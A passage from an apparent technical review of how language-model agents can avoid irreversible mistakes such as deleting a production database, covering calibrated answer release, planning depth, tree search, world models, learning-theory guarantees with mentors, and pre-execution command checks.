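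The drawback is that the program often releases nothing. At a 5% target, it released no answers on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was a set of school mathematics problems, on which the model was wrong only 5% of the time to begin with. On those problems, the program released 71.7% of answers, and 2.6% of the released answers were wrong.

The paper's main results look more favourable because the target varies by benchmark, from 5% to 25%. For each benchmark, Khosravi and Huo chose the lowest target at which at least one competing method that relies on a fixed calibration set released anything. For medical licensing questions, this was 20%, and the program released 39.4% of answers, of which 11.4% were wrong. However, their opening example is a hospital that allows at most 5% errors, and at that target the program released none of the medical answers in these tests. The method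 also released nothing in 9 of 16 cases when the questions were arranged in deliberately difficult orders, although Khosravi and Huo claim in the abstract that it never refuses everything in any test.

If a model's confidence does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones well enough to meet the target, the program should release nothing. For the database agent, even a 5% target error rate is about five times the break-even probability. A stricter target would need much more evidence, since the time to approve a threshold grows with the inverse square of the gap between its error rate and the target. To collect that evidence for deletions, someone would have to find out where each connection led, including the connections the agent was not allowed to act on.

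All the benchmarks test single answers to questions, so the results do not show how the method would perform on a sequence of actions. An agent that misidentifies a database at the start may repeat the mistake in every later command.

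## How far ahead to plan before acting

Once an agent has estimated its probabilities and decided how heavily to weigh a disaster, it still has to decide how many steps of its plan to commit to before looking at the system again. This number is its commitment length. It differs from how far ahead the agent thinks. A chess player, for example, may work out ten moves but plays only one before looking at the board again.

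### Three kinds of plan

An agent can choose one action at a time, after reading the result of the last. ReAct works this way, and so does MemPlan, which solves a new symbolic problem after every action. An agent can also write a full plan to the goal and revise it only when an action fails. A third option is a contingent plan, which states what the agent will do after each possible observation.

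In the database example, suppose the agent can run checks with independent errors or ask the owner, who always knows the answer. Each check lowers the plan's value by 1, and asking the owner lowers it by 5. An agent with the full plan "check, then delete" would delete the database whatever the check showed, because "recent writes" is a normal result, not an error. The plan's value is −92, which is the −91 of deleting at once minus 1 for the check that the agent ignored. Repairing the plan on failure does not help, since deleting production also returns a success message.

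An agent that takes one step at a time and compares only the immediate value of each step would ask the owner, because her answer is worth 4 and a single check is worth 2.1. The following contingent plan is worth 5.6:

1. Run the check. If it shows "recent writes", leave the database alone and report back.
2. If it shows "no recent writes", run it again at a different time of day.
3. If the second result is also "no recent writes", delete the database. If not, ask the owner, and delete only if she says that the connection leads to the copy.
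4. If anything else turns up, such as an error message or unfamiliar table names, stop and make a new plan.

Under the two-state model, this plan deletes the copy 81% of the time, deletes nothing 19% of the time, and destroys production about once in 4,000 runs. The agent needs the owner's help in fewer than 9% of runs, so the plan is better than asking her at the start.

An agent that commits to one step at a time can do as well as an agent with a contingent plan if it works out the rest of the plan before each step. But an agent with a contingent plan makes it before the results arrive, so the user can approve it in advance and a program can enforce it. This also protects against belief inertia, because the agent has already decided how recent writes would affect the deletion.

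The drawback is that contingent plans can become very large. A plan with ten steps and two possible results per step can have 1,023 decision points, and a real tool can return almost any text. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that programs that compute contingent plans also need a complete, hand-written model of the task. A plan for a single irreversible decision can stay short if it branches only on results that would change the decision and has a default, such as step 4, for everything else.

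### An experiment on commitment length

Huang and colleagues compared cautious agents, which plan only as far as their observations allow, with bold agents, which guess the missing facts and plan all the way to the goal. The bold agents replanned only when the environment rejected an action. The researchers tested both approaches with a language model either as a planner, which wrote the actions itself, or as a formalizer, which wrote a symbolic problem in PDDL for a classical planner to solve.

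The experiments used two text environments with 100 problems each. In Coin Collector, the agent has to fetch a coin from a named room in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms connect. In a simplified version of ALFWorld, the agent has to find a household object and move it to a container or surface in another room. The models were DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

In some Coin Collector runs, the bold agents also received ten statistics about the layouts, such as that room 2 lies directly east of room 1 in 86% of the problems. These are the average results per problem across the three models:

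| Method | Success | Failed attempts | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious planner | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Bold planner | 99% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Bold planner with statistics | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Cautious formalizer | 92% | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| Bold formalizer | 91% | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Bold formalizer with statistics | 90% | 2.1 | 3.3 |

How far ahead the agents committed hardly affected success, but the cautious agents had far fewer failed attempts. With the statistics, the bold planner made about 40% fewer model calls than the cautious one, saving 1.8 calls per problem, but it had 1.5 more failed attempts. Bold planning was therefore preferable only if avoiding a failed attempt was worth less than about 1.2 model calls. Without the statistics, that threshold was only about 0.2 calls.

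The 40% saving does not come from commitment alone, because the cautious agents never received the statistics. Huang and colleagues count any use of unobserved information as commitment, even using it to choose which room to explore next. A cautious agent that used the statistics only to choose rooms might also have needed fewer calls, but they did not test one.

The household tasks gave similar results for planners. With Qwen, the cautious planner averaged 0.14 failed attempts and 5.9 calls, while the bold planner averaged 2.7 failed attempts and 3.7 calls. But cautious formalizers made more failed attempts than bold ones with both DeepSeek (11.6 against 10.7) and Qwen (5.3 against 3.1). Neither kind of formalizer was reliable. With Qwen, only 30% of the cautious formalizer's runs and 26% of the bold one's succeeded.

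Errors in tracking known facts can cancel the benefit of caution. In Coin Collector, DeepSeek's cautious formalizer made no risky assumptions about unseen rooms. Almost all its failures happened because the model left the agent's old location in the problem file, so the plan started from the wrong room.

### Wrong assumptions that produce no error

When an attempt failed in these experiments, the environment rejected the action, such as a move through a wall, and stayed unchanged. The agent lost only time and model calls. Huang and colleagues recommend cautious planning when failures are serious or irreversible, but their experiments did not include irreversible harm.

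Coin Collector carries out moves by direction, so an agent that goes east expecting room 2 may arrive in room 5 without an error message. This happened in 809 of the bold agents' 3,953 planning rounds, or about 20%. In 805 of those rounds, the environment rejected a later action in the same plan, so the agent usually discovered its mistake at least one step late. If the next step had been an irreversible action such as a deletion, it might have succeeded in the wrong place, as one did at PocketOS.

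When given the statistics, the bold formalizers also often wrote the more probable connections into the PDDL problem as if they had observed them. This is partly because an ordinary PDDL problem can't record an 86% chance, and the more probable connection is usually the better guess. But Gemini sometimes wrote in a probable connection after observing that it was absent. It contradicted known facts 0.79 times per problem with the statistics, compared with 0.47 without them.

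A plan that depends on several statistics is less reliable than one that depends on a single statistic, even when all of them are accurate. If a route needs three connections, each with an independent 86% chance of existing, the whole route exists only 64% of the time. The researchers calculated their statistics from the test problems, so the results do not show how well the agents would have performed with inaccurate statistics.

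### Changing the commitment length during a task

Huang and colleagues also tested two hybrids. In the "free" version, the model chose how much to assume. In the "fixed" version, it started with bold plans and switched to cautious ones after a set number of failures. With the statistics, the planners in Coin Collector averaged:

| Planner | Failed attempts | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1.5 | 2.5 |
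| Free hybrid | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Fixed hybrid | 1.1 | 2.9 |

The free hybrid behaved almost like the bold planner, so letting the model decide made little difference. The fixed hybrid had fewer failures but made a few more calls. Hybrids were less reliable for formalizers. DeepSeek's fixed hybrid had more failed attempts than either its bold or its cautious formalizer, mainly because it lost track of the agent's location.

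The fixed hybrid is risky for irreversible actions because it becomes cautious only after a failure, and the first failure may be the deletion of production. It would be safer to set the commitment length according to whether the next steps are reversible. The agent could commit to a long run of reversible steps, then check the current state again before any irreversible one. This would save model calls on most of the task and keep the agent from deleting production based on an outdated assumption.

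### Trying branches in the real environment

An agent can also compare several possible futures before it commits to one. Tree search starts from the current state, tries different actions, scores the results and continues from the most promising ones. When a branch goes badly, the program returns to an earlier state and tries another branch.

If the program tries the actions for real, it needs a way to return to an earlier state. In test environments, it can reset the whole system and repeat the actions that led there. A live website can't be reset this way, so if one branch deletes a record, every branch tried afterward starts without that record.

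Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025), in *WebOperator*, designed a tree search that treats irreversible steps separately. It works roughly as follows:

1. A language model proposes several actions on the current page, and the program removes invalid ones and duplicates.
2. The program flags actions that may change stored data. It flags most buttons and the Enter key, but not links or buttons with labels such as "search" or "back".
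3. It scores the actions and tends to try safe ones first. It delays flagged ones until there is good reason to take them.
4. To return to an earlier page, it repeats the necessary steps in a second browser tab and compares each page with its stored record. If they differ, it gives up the attempt.
5. After each action, it examines the requests that the browser sent. If they suggest that the action changed data on the server, the program discards all earlier states and starts a new search tree from the current page.

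With GPT-4o, WebOperator completed 54.6% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a collection of simulated websites. An ablation on 155 tasks shows which parts helped:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Several proposed actions, no tree search | 54.8% |
| With simple tree search | 51.6% |
| With separate handling of destructive actions and faster returns | 51.6% |
| With the rule for choosing which action to try next | 58.7% |
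| With trial returns in a second tab | 60.0% |

Simple tree search made the agent slightly worse. Discarding outdated states did not change the overall success rate. The agent improved only when Dihan and colleagues added the selection rule, which delays destructive actions. That rule also accounts for progress and when to finish, so the ablation does not show how much of the gain came from the delay. The differences are also small. Compared with the version without search, simple search solved five fewer tasks and the full system solved eight more.

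Only about 37% of the actions that the program flagged in advance changed stored data, so it often delayed harmless steps. Missing a destructive action is a worse error, because the check in step 5 can detect it only after the change has happened. Starting a new tree at that point keeps the search consistent but does not restore the data. The second tab has a similar limit, because it normally connects to the same server as the first. WebArena's score also measures whether the agent completes the task, not how much damage it does along the way.

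### Imagining outcomes instead

The alternative is to predict what each action would do without carrying it out, using a program called a world model. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WebDreamer, an early version for web agents that uses a language model as the world model. At each step, a language model proposes several actions, describes how the page would change after each, and scores the results as complete, on track or incorrect. The agent carries out the action with the best average score, looks at the real page and starts again, so its commitment length is one even when it predicts several steps ahead.

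Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with an agent that did not look ahead and with a tree search that reset the test environment. All three used GPT-4o. The success rates below cover three simulated websites, and the other columns give averages for the shopping site:

| Method | Success | Real steps | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 17.6% | 4.5 | 88 |
| Tree search with resets | 26.2% | 11.4 | 786 |
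| WebDreamer | 23.6% | 4.5 | 179 |

WebDreamer gained about two thirds as much as the real search in less than a quarter of the time. It also worked on live websites, where the researchers could not run the real search, and raised success from 26% to 37% on one set of 100 live tasks. In an ablation, scoring the proposed actions without imagining their results helped only slightly, so the predictions were useful.

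The gains depended on the quality of the world model. With a small general-purpose model making the predictions, success on the simulated sites was 17.2%, slightly lower than with no look-ahead. The gains shrank when WebDreamer predicted two or three steps ahead instead of one, because the model began to propose actions that would not be available on the pages it had predicted. Errors also accumulated from one predicted step to the next.

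### Later world models

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models that work with text, reports that a shallow search takes little computation but can miss later consequences, and that the computation needed grows exponentially with depth. With three possible actions per step, a full search needs 3 predictions to look one step ahead and 120 to look four steps ahead.

Some later systems try to improve the predictions. *R-WoM* (2025) retrieves outside information so that the model relies less on outdated or invented knowledge. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026), which is for office software, first predicts a description of what will change, then an image of the new screen. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) covers seven kinds of environment, including command lines and operating systems.

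Other papers use the predictions differently. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) also uses the world model when proposing actions. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) simulates a whole sequence of tool calls and revises the sequence before the agent carries it out. The agent can then commit to more steps at once, but a mistake in an early prediction can affect every later call.

Better knowledge of websites or software does not correct a wrong belief about the system at hand. Even if the PocketOS agent had understood exactly what deleting a volume does and predicted the result before acting, it would probably have predicted the loss of a staging volume, because it believed the volume belonged to staging.

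*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by letting the simulator read the live system. Given a proposed action, a separate agent looks up files, records or logs through read-only tools, using what it finds to choose what to read next. It then predicts the result, if necessary by running a short program on the data. Several candidate plans can use the same live system this way without interfering with one another.

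An agent can need far fewer reads if it chooses each one based on what it has already read. Suppose the relevant fact lies at the end of three lookups, each of which points to one of ten possible next records. An agent that follows the chain needs at most 4 reads. An agent that must choose all its reads in advance may need about 900 to keep its error rate at 10%, according to a lower bound that Li and colleagues prove.

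Using the method, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 62% of simulated airline customer service tasks with one candidate plan and 86% with 16. With an earlier simulator that made each prediction from a single fixed prompt, it completed 46% and 60%. Across all the tests, the new method's success rate was 40 percentage points higher on average. But it completed only 23% of office tasks that involved three applications, even with 16 candidates.

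In the database example, a simulator of this kind might read the server's name before predicting the effect of the deletion. The benefit would come mostly from reading the name, so the simulation is another way to gather information. It cannot reveal anything the read-only tools do not show, such as an unrecorded dependence on the copy. The method also assumes that the live system does not change while the agent plans. If a colleague changes it between the prediction and the deletion, the prediction could be wrong.

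Agents may also fail to use a good simulator. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave vision-language models the option of simulating their actions in games, navigation and robot tasks. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. Most models still did worse on average with access to it, though the GPT-5 family was an exception. Across these tasks and a set of questions about images, some models used simulation in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused about 15% of the predictions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the result is a reason to have a program run the simulations before every irreversible action, as WebDreamer does before every step, instead of letting the model decide whether to simulate.

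### Which steps should come first

In *Interactive Planning Using Large Language Models for Partially Observable Robotic Tasks* (Sun, Jha and colleagues, 2024), a robot is told to throw away the empty cup but cannot see which of two cups is empty. It can find out by picking up a cup and reading its own force sensor. It can put a full cup back on the table but cannot recover a drink from the bin, so it should check the cup's weight before throwing it away.

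The same reasoning gives a general rule for ordering the steps of a plan. Suppose the agent is ready to take an irreversible action that has a probability p of being a mistake. A mistake loses L, and a correct action gains G. Another step, such as a check, would catch a share s of the mistakes but would also stop a share f of the correct actions. Taking that step first improves the expected result by

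s × p × L − f × (1 − p) × G − c − d,

where c is the cost of the step and d is the cost of delaying the irreversible action. After one reassuring check of the database, a second, independent one is worth the 4.8 calculated earlier, minus c and d.

If the task requires the informative step anyway, c drops out because the agent incurs it in either order. Suppose the user also asked for a list of every database connection and the server behind it. If the agent makes the list first, it also learns which server its own connection reaches. The deletion is then worth 9.9 instead of 3.8, so the agent should make the list first unless the delay loses more than about 6.1.

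Reversible steps should often come first, even if they provide no information about the target, because they may fail. Suppose the agent has to build a new copy of the database and delete the old one. The build has a 10% chance of failing, in which case the old copy would be worth 30. Deleting first has an expected loss of 3, which the agent can avoid by building first if there is enough storage for both copies. If there isn't, the agent has to delete first and should include the expected loss of 3 when it decides whether to start the job.

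The agent should therefore take reversible and informative steps first and leave irreversible ones until last, unless the delay would do more harm than the earlier steps would do good. It can skip informative steps whose benefit doesn't justify the resources they use.

### When waiting loses

Suppose that the agent has seen one reassuring check. The stale copy shares a disk with a live booking service, and the disk will be full in ten minutes. The service will then stop, at a loss of 50, unless the agent deletes the copy first. A second check would have independent errors only if the agent waited an hour. The choices are worth:

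| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Delete now | +3.5 |
| Wait for the second check, then decide | −42.4 |
| Do nothing | −50 |

Deleting now is worth slightly less than the usual 3.8 because the agent might delete production by mistake and still fail to free the disk. Waiting makes that mistake less likely, but it gains only 3.8 after accounting for the check itself, and the delay would lose 50. If these are the only choices, the agent should delete now.

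The agent may have a reversible way to gain time, though. If it could add temporary storage at a cost of 2, it could run the second check and then decide, for an expected value of 5.6. It should look for such an option before accepting that a deadline forces an irreversible action.

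## What can be guaranteed when the dangers are unknown

The calculations so far assume that the agent knows what could go wrong and roughly how likely it is. The database agent, for example, knows that deleting production would lose 1,000. On an unfamiliar system, an agent may not know which of its actions lead to a dead end. Learning theory offers very few guarantees for such an agent unless the agent has outside help.

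### Two levers

Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps and two levers. Lever A always pays 0.5. Lever B pays 1 in one possible world, but in the other it ends all reward for good. The agent can find out which world it is in only by pulling B. Compared with an agent that knew the answer from the start, it loses:

| When the agent first pulls B | Loss if B is safe | Loss if B is a trap |
|---|---|---|
| At the first step | 0 | 500 |
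| After 500 steps | 250 | 250 |
| Never | 500 | 0 |

However long the agent waits, the two losses add up to at least 500, so one of them must be at least 250. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the average losses also add up to at least 500. With a million steps, the minimum rises from 250 to 250,000, so the loss per step doesn't shrink. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same argument with two worlds in which the safe and fatal actions are swapped.

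An agent that assigns a probability to each world can still choose sensibly by pulling B if B is more likely to be safe than not. That gives the best average result, but no protection if the agent is wrong.

Learning theorists call the loss shown in the table "regret". Most algorithms with proven limits on regret rely on an assumption that removes the trap. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes several such assumptions. Some theorists assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, or that someone resets it from time to time. Others compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current position. By that standard, an agent incurs no regret after pulling the fatal lever, because none of its later actions can change the outcome.

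### Agents that try everything

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any environment that a computer could simulate, it eventually performs about as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. This sounds undemanding. But Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it no longer has any way to destroy itself. The argument goes roughly like this:

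1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only a limited number of times.
2. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but rewards one more try with the maximum payment forever.
3. An agent that must do well in every computable environment cannot ignore this possibility, so it has to keep trying every course of action.
4. If one of them has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has only a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000 tries, and the chance keeps falling towards zero.

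The proof assumes that the real environment does not offer nearly maximal reward forever, because an agent that found such reward could stop exploring.

The theorem limits what a designer can promise. It doesn't mean that language-model agents will fall into every trap, because they have no such guarantee and do not try everything. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent which maximises expected reward may sensibly stop exploring. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing until some unknown date, which may never come, and 1 after that. Trying the second action is worth 0.59 at the start. After a failure at step 100, another try is worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying it, even though it may be missing a higher reward.

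### Delegating to someone who avoids traps

Kosoy lets the agent hand any step to an advisor and watch what it does. The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it has at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action. Otherwise, the advisor can be quite poor at the task.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. It picks one at random, weighted by its beliefs, follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If not, the action could be a trap, so the agent delegates the step to the advisor.

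In the lever example, suppose the advisor pulls B one time in ten if B is safe, and never if it is a trap. A simplified version of the agent could delegate up to 44 steps to the advisor. If the advisor pulls B during those steps, the agent knows that B is safe. Otherwise it settles for A. If B is safe, the chance that the agent misses this is only 1%. Its average loss is about 9 if B is safe and 0 if B is a trap. Without the advisor, at least one of the two losses would be 250 or more.

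Kosoy's general bounds depend on H, the number of steps ahead that the agent cares about rewards. Total regret grows no faster than H^(3/4), and the number of delegated steps very likely grows no faster than H^(1/4). If H becomes 16 times as large, the bound on delegated steps about doubles and the bound on regret per step falls by about half. But the regret bound also grows with the number of hypotheses, and a list of a million would multiply it by more than a billion. The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

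### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent on a live system seldom sees exactly the same situation twice, so it has to generalise from the help it has already received. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study when it can do this safely. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the action they would take. The agent tries to maximise its chance of finishing without a catastrophe, but it never observes how risky an action was.

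The first result is that an agent that asks the mentor about a shrinking share of its steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. When situations fall into enough unrelated groups, the agent never asks about most groups and has to guess what to do in them.

The positive result relies on these assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy, from a known class of policies simple enough to learn from examples.
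- An action that the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If the two situations are a distance d apart, using the mentor's action from one in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × d, for some constant L.
- The agent can measure how far a new situation is from the ones it has already asked about.

The agent asks some questions at random to learn which policy best predicts the mentor. It follows that policy's advice if the mentor has already chosen the same action in a similar enough situation, and otherwise asks. If n numbers describe each situation, then over T steps, leaving out constants,

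extra chance of catastrophe ≤ T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

questions ≤ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × log T.

The extra chance is how much more likely a catastrophe is over the whole run than if the mentor had taken every action. Both this extra chance and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor approach zero as T grows.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that must also earn reward. It defines regret as the gap between the agent's total reward and what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so regret includes all the reward an agent misses after falling into a trap. Over T steps, with n numbers describing the situation, regret and the number of questions both grow no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million steps, this term comes to about 32,000 questions (3% of steps) when n is 1. When n is 10, it comes to about 53% of steps, and an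 agent asking that often would be far from self-sufficient. The researchers say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting from existing records could greatly reduce the need for questions.

### Assuming the worst of the likely worlds

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design a pessimistic agent. It collects its most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches β, then applies the worst-plausible-model rule from earlier to them. If the agent with the levers is 70% sure that B is safe, then at β = 60% it considers only that world and pulls B. At β = 95% it must also consider the world where B is a trap, so it pulls A.

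The agent lets a mentor act instead when it believes that the mentor might get clearly more reward than its own cautious plan would, or that any plan it chose might get no reward. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5, the agent will come to favour the first.

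Their safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. The probability that the agent ever causes a particular event for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/w.

Here w is the probability the agent initially assigns to a world that matches the real one until the event happens and then gives no reward forever. The agent cannot distinguish this world from the real one before the event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps taking it into account. If w is one in a million, β must be at least 99.999999% to keep the bound at or below 1%.

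The developer doesn't have to say which events are bad, but the theorem applies to harmless new events too. An agent pessimistic enough to protect an unfamiliar production database might also refuse to delete an unfamiliar stale copy until the mentor did it. Cohen and Hutter add that the agent is computable only if its set of models is very simple.

### What carries over to language-model agents

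Plaut and colleagues assume an agent with no prior knowledge, but a language model has been trained on many accounts of deleted databases and leaked passwords. It therefore starts out knowing about many common traps, which is the kind of outside information needed in the lever problem. However, *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) reports that agents which scored almost perfectly on questions about risks often failed to recognise the same risks in a concrete task, and failed even more often to avoid them when acting. The agent also can't work out from general knowledge where its connection leads, and its hypotheses may not include the true danger.

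Recognising an unfamiliar situation is harder still. The 2025 guarantee assumes that the agent sees the whole state and measures distances perfectly. If production and the copy return the same text, the distance between them is zero, and an agent that once received help with the copy will treat production as familiar. Even when the text differs, it may differ by only one word in a server name. A useful measure of distance would have to treat that word as a large change while ignoring thousands of harmless differences in wording. Plaut and colleagues describe detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably as a major open problem.

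Pessimism may carry over more directly to training. Developers often reward a model for completing tasks and penalise it for moving away from a base model that imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that this penalty is a weak safeguard. When the base model is unsure what a person would do, it gives some probability to actions that no person would take, so the trained model can take them with little penalty. A pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models of the person assigns, and asks for help with the remaining probability. A model that stays close to this imitator also stays close to the person. However, it may be that no useful model can stay close enough, and the need for human help may never end.

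### When the helper errs or tires

All of these guarantees rely on a helper who almost never makes a fatal mistake, which is a lot to expect of a busy person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Test results relayed by Hyrax, a software vendor, are more worrying. People caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. These figures are second-hand, and Anthropic had a product decision to defend, but the pattern fits the approval fatigue that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes.

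The theorems' guarantees weaken if the advisor or mentor makes even rare mistakes. If Kosoy's advisor pulled a fatal lever B just 1% of the time, 44 delegated steps would have a 36% chance of ending all reward. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor, and a mentor who is safe on 99.9% of steps has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely. The assumption of a fixed policy also fails when people get tired, because they may answer the same request differently late in the day. In simulations in *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025), learning from an expert who often chose at random brought no improvement in the worst case, and a deliberately misleading expert could make the agent do worse than it would have alone.

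Developers can change what they ask of the helper. In the theorems, the mentor chooses the action, but when an agent requests permission, a person judges an action the agent has chosen. Cohen and colleagues warn that a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is too complicated to think of, and may not recognise the danger when someone else proposes it. The database agent should therefore ask the owner which server holds the stale copy and compare the answer with the server it is connected to, rather than ask "May I delete this database?", which is much easier to approve without thinking. It should also ask only before irreversible actions, so that the owner gets fewer questions.

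Cohen and Hutter allow the helper to be any policy already known to be safe, even an unskilled one. It could be a script rather than a person, such as one that deletes only databases on a list kept by the owner. The script won't make mistakes from fatigue, but its reliability depends on the list.

If no reliable helper is available, the agent can stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told agents built on 12 models to quit when they were not confident, and tested them on ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the results of tool calls. On a scale from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. These averages don't show how often an agent still did something disastrous, and the method relies on the agent noticing its own doubt. Stopping is also safe only if the agent can leave the system as it is. An agent that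 quits halfway through moving a live database may leave customers without a service. For tasks like that, the 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues suggests that it may be better not to use an agent unless some mentor is almost always safe.

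## Guarding the irreversible step and recovering from a wrong one

An agent's decision doesn't affect the database until a program sends the request. Before then, developers can check the request and prepare a way to recover in case the checks miss a mistake. In the database example, the agent has seen one reassuring check. There is a 0.61% chance that it is about to delete production, and deleting is worth +3.8.

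### Testing whether a command is valid

The check that takes the least computation uses ordinary code to test whether the computer can carry out a command as written. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) presents a checker that does this for shell commands, the instructions an agent types at a command line. The checker tests whether the command's syntax is correct, whether the named program is installed, and whether each option appears in that program's help text, usually in less than three milliseconds.

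The test set contained 9,930 commands for 482 tools. A fifth were valid commands from a human-written collection. Althoubi made the rest invalid by inserting a program that did not exist, broken syntax, or an option the tool lacked. The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and raised false alarms on 10.0% of the valid ones. The syntax and program checks caught half of the invalid commands. All the false alarms came from the option check, which sometimes failed to extract a real option from the help text.

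When the checker skipped one ambiguous kind of option, false alarms fell to 7.0% and it caught just as many errors. However, none of the inserted errors used that kind of option, so the test could not have revealed any errors missed by skipping it.

False alarms would matter more in practice, because most of an agent's commands are probably valid. If 2% were invalid, about five in six alarms would be false. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only when it fails the syntax or program check, and warning the agent about doubtful options.

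A second experiment tested how code edits can go wrong when a file has changed since the agent read it. Edits that specified line numbers corrupted 99.1% of files without an error message when the lines had shifted by one. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace simply failed when they found no match. Edits that named a function changed the wrong one 12.7% of the time, even in unchanged files, because some files contained several functions with the same name.

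An open database connection, like a line number, specifies where to act but not what should be there. The agent could include the expected server name and database identifier in its deletion request, and a program could refuse the request if they did not match the target. The expected values must come from somewhere other than the connection, such as the owner's instructions, because values read from the connection will always match.

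### Why a valid command can still be wrong

Althoubi's checker does not test whether the intended change is correct. The PocketOS deletion would probably have passed such a check, because the request was valid and the token authorised it. The agent's mistake was about what the volume contained.

Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, studied this problem in simulated computer networks. Agents built on ten models had to repair faults one command at a time. The same command could repair one network and damage another, depending on the network's state. The researchers reconstructed that state after every command and gave each command the score

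broken parts before − broken parts after − 1.

A command that repairs one part scores 0, one that changes nothing scores −1, and one that breaks a working part scores −2.

The researchers then trained programs to predict harm before a command ran. One program used what an operator could see, such as the command, the network's condition and the model's confidence. It missed 15.5 of every 100 cases in which damage followed within three steps, counting the command as the first. Another used internal signals showing how much different parts of the model had contributed to the command. It missed 9.5 of every 100, or 38% fewer.

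A separate language model, fine-tuned to judge the commands, was best at predicting immediate effects and became less accurate over longer periods. All these tests used recorded runs, so they do not show how an agent would respond if a program blocked its commands. Reading the internal signals also requires access to the model's inner workings, which users of most commercial models lack.

### A second model that judges policy and facts

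*Think Before You Act*, a paper on a system called JevAct, combines ordinary code with a second model. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes the process like this:

1. Before the agent starts work, a language model turns a company's policy into code checks and yes-or-no questions for each tool that changes data.
2. When the agent proposes such a change, the code checks facts in the records, such as dates and amounts.
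3. A separate model called Kev answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed a cancellation. It returns probabilities instead of writing text.
4. If the program finds a violation, it tells the agent what is wrong and asks for a revised proposal. It can do this twice.

The researchers tested JevAct on 50 airline customer service tasks from τ²-bench, with three runs per task. These are the percentages of tasks that each agent completed in all three runs:

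| Agent's model | Without JevAct | With JevAct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 76 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48 | 44 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 42 | 50 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68 | 66 |

Four agents improved and two got worse. Each task accounts for two percentage points, so four of the six differences are only one or two tasks. On telecom tasks, all eight agents improved, by an average of 16.9 points, but those tasks also used a check that stopped agents from giving up too early. The telecom gain disappeared when a different model played the customer.

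Much of JevAct's benefit on the airline tasks may come from its code checks. In a single-run ablation with GPT-4.1, success was 50% without JevAct, 68% with only the code checks, 57% with only Kev's questions, and 72% with both. Sending every proposed change back once, whether or not it was wrong, left success at 50%. In another test, however, sending every change back helped gpt-oss-120b as much as the full system did, so that agent may have benefited mainly from a second attempt.

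A call can also follow the policy and still be wrong. Among 260 labelled calls from development runs, 101 were incorrect, and 42 of those broke none of the rules that JevAct's questions covered. The questions were about the company's policy, not what the particular customer wanted. Even if every question had been answered correctly, JevAct would have missed about 42% of the errors.

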